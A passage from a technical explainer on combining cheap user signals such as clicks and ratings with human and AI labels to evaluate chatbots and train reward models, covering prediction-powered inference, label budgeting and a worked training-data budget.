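| 0.9 | 81% | 1,620 | $7,598 |

These savings assume unlimited signals, so more traffic cannot increase them.

In the earlier example of the flattering answer, the correlation between a user's signal and a label with a 25% flip rate is about 0.05, so a million signals reduce the number of labels needed by only five. The correction removes the 20-point error, but it relies almost entirely on the labels. With λ fixed at 1, adding the signals would make 2,000 labels only as useful as about 1,050 labels without them.

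If we consider only noise, those million signals were as informative as 10,000 error-free records, but that figure assumed that the company knew the flip rates exactly. Prediction-powered inference assumes nothing about how signals relate to preferences, so it must estimate the relation from the labels. The signals give a very precise estimate that 51.5% of records favour the flattering answer, but only the labels can show how that percentage relates to users' preferences.

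A rare signal correlates weakly with what it measures, even when it is accurate. Suppose that half of all messages satisfy the user, one in 1,000 gets a heart, and every heart goes to a satisfying message. The correlation between hearts and satisfaction is only 0.03, because nearly all satisfying messages have no heart. Using hearts would save two labels in 2,000. A reward model trained on hearts can save more, because it scores every message.

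Results on real data vary widely. In *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018) combined automatic scores with human judgements of summaries and answers to questions, and cut costs by only 7% to 13%. They also proved that no other unbiased method could have saved more. They attribute the small savings to both the automatic scores and the questions the judges were asked, so clearer questions might save as much as a better score would.

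Gao and colleagues tested the method on machine translation, where automatic scores are better. When they used only one AI judge, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true difference between two systems only about 30% of the time. Correcting its judgments with human labels brought this close to 95% and gave narrower intervals than human labels alone. But these scores were designed to measure translation quality, whereas clicks have many causes besides quality.

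They also found that judging both systems on the same texts nearly always helps. With human labels alone, using different texts for each system raised the variance by 16% to 181%, depending on the dataset. A company comparing two chatbots may therefore save more by giving both the same prompts than by adding signals.

With few labels, a weak signal may not help, because the company has to estimate λ from those same labels. Song and colleagues cite a result that, for normally distributed data, the signal helps only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of labels. A correlation of 0.05 therefore requires more than 402 labels. With 100 labels, the correlation must be above 0.10.

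### How many cases to label

If each extra signal costs money, the company has to decide how to divide its budget. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, worked out the best share of cases to label:

share = √( (c / C) · E / (V − E) )

Here c is the cost of a signal, C is the cost of a label, E is the average squared difference between signal and label, and V is the variance of the labels. In the example of rephrased questions, E is 0.15 and V is about 0.24. If a signal costs 6 cents and a label $4.69, the best share of conversations to label is 15%. A budget of $10,000 then pays for signals on about 13,100 conversations and labels on 1,960 of them. Reaching the same accuracy with labels alone would cost about $13,300.

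The formula also shows that the company should stop using the signal and label every case if E is close to V or larger. This applies to the flattering answer, where E is 0.48 and V is 0.25. A company that already records a useful signal pays nothing for more of it, so it should use every record and spend the whole budget on labels.

When the signal is much less reliable for some cases than for others, the company can label the less reliable cases more often. The best probability of labelling a case is proportional to the typical size of the signal's error for that case, up to a maximum of one. The company then weights each label by one divided by the probability of labelling that case.

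In a test on Arena conversations, this method needed about 40% of the usual budget to estimate how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1. However, that test used a small AI model in place of the signal and a larger one in place of the human. Another test used real human labels of whether answers were correct and supported by a source. The method still saved money there, but choosing cases by difficulty saved little more than choosing them at random.

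Later work covers more complicated budgeting decisions. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes how to divide money among sources that differ in price and accuracy. As the budget grows, the method moves from cheap sources to more expensive and accurate ones. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026) adds the choice of whether to pay for an AI score before asking a person, and notes that a human label adds less information once the AI has scored the case.

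### When many people see the same item

Averaging can turn a weak signal into a strong one if many people react to the same item. Suppose 3% of viewers click on a typical ad, and the true click rates of different ads have a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. Whether one person clicks has a correlation of only 0.02 with the ad's true click rate. The average click rate over 2,000 views has a correlation of 0.62, which rises to 0.93 over 20,000 views.

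If the goal is clicks, no labels are needed. If the goal is for readers to find the ads useful, averaging clicks over many views helps only to the extent that useful ads get more clicks. For example, if the correlation between usefulness and the true click rate is 0.5, 2,000 views per ad reduce the number of labels needed by about 10%, and 20,000 views reduce it by 21%. The reduction cannot exceed 25%, however many views each ad gets.

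A chatbot's answer usually has one reader, so its signal is a single reaction, which correlates only weakly with the answer's quality. Pooling reactions to similar answers reduces the noise but not any bias the reactions share.

### From a corrected average to a reward

Prediction-powered inference can show that a new model satisfies 61% of users instead of 70%, but training needs a score for each response. Song and colleagues explain the general form of the method, which applies the same correction to a training loss. It calculates the loss as if the signals were true, then uses the labelled cases to estimate the error in that loss and subtracts it. The guarantees hold for convex losses, which have no false minimum where training could get stuck. The loss of a full neural network is not convex, but the loss for a final layer fitted to a fixed language model can be.

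A simpler method is to correct each kind of conversation separately, but this leaves few labels for each kind. If 2,000 labels give an estimate with a standard error of 2.2 points, dividing them evenly among 20 kinds of conversation raises the standard error for each kind to about 10 points.

A company can get more from the same labels if it makes assumptions about its signals. For example, when users copy 20% of a certain kind of answer, the method that Wang and colleagues propose cannot determine whether users are satisfied with 80% or 25% of those answers. In the first case, 75% of the uncopied answers are satisfactory, compared with 6% in the second. If annotators judge 100 uncopied answers, about 63 of their labels will be favourable in the first case and 28 in the second, even with a flip rate of 25%. The company can therefore distinguish the two cases with $469 of labels.

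The company can then use millions of copies to compare answers of that kind, as long as users are equally likely to copy each answer they like. If they are more likely to copy the short ones, the reward will favour short answers. Prediction-powered inference avoids this risk by making weaker assumptions, but it saves few labels as a result.

### A worked budget

Suppose a firm runs a general chatbot with a million conversations a month and has $100,000 for one round of training data. It already records thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and rephrased questions, and may use them for training. It could spend the money as follows.

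| | Number | Price | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI labels for pairs of answers to recent prompts | 100,000 | $0.02 | $2,000 |
| Trained annotators' labels for doubtful pairs | 6,000 | $4.69 | $28,140 |
| Random test set of 2,000 pairs, three labels each | 6,000 | $4.69 | $28,140 |
| Specialists' labels for pairs that depend on a fact | 200 | $75 | $15,000 |
| Survey of randomly chosen users, a week later | 1,000 | $10 | $10,000 |
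| Labels for the updated model's answers | 3,500 | $4.69 | $16,415 |
| Total | | | $99,695 |

The random test set receives as much money as the labels for doubtful pairs because it can reveal mistakes that the AI judge makes confidently. The survey checks the annotators by showing whether users are satisfied with the kinds of answers that annotators prefer. With 1,000 replies, its standard error is about 1.6 percentage points. The last group of labels is for retraining the reward model after the update.

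In this plan, signals help choose which conversations to label, and after the release they can show in an A/B test whether users return less often. They are not part of the reward. They can also make the survey slightly more precise. If rephrased questions correlate at 0.3 with the survey answers, prediction-powered inference saves 9% of the survey's cost, or $900, for the same precision. At a correlation of 0.05 it would save $25, which is less than it costs to set up.

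The firm should adjust the plan as results come in. If labels for doubtful pairs stop improving test-set accuracy after the first 3,000, the rest of that money would be better spent on specialists or a larger survey. If the firm had no system for recording signals, building and running one at the $600,000 a year assumed earlier would cost six times the budget.

Other products call for a different mixture. The table gives a reasonable starting point for five of them.

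| Product | Distance from signal to goal | Same item seen by many? | Harm from a mistake | Price of a label | Main source of reward | Use of the other source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ads meant to get clicks | Very short | Yes | Usually low | Low | Clicks | A few labels to catch misleading or repetitive ads |
| Code suggestions | Short | No, but nearly all get a response | Low if the programmer checks them | High | Accepted suggestions | Automatic tests, and some expert review |
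| General chatbot | Long | No | Moderate | Moderate | Labels, from people and AI | Signals to choose cases and to test releases |
| Companion chatbot | Long, and users may reward harm | No | High for some users | Moderate | Labels under careful guidelines | Signals as a warning, with delayed surveys |
| Medical advice | Long, since users cannot judge accuracy | No | High | Very high | Specialists for hard cases, AI labels elsewhere | Complaints to find cases for review |

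When these conditions conflict, the harm a mistake could cause should usually take priority. A loan advertisement may get thousands of clicks, which measure the advertiser's goal almost perfectly, but a misleading one can cost a reader far more than it costs to have someone check it.
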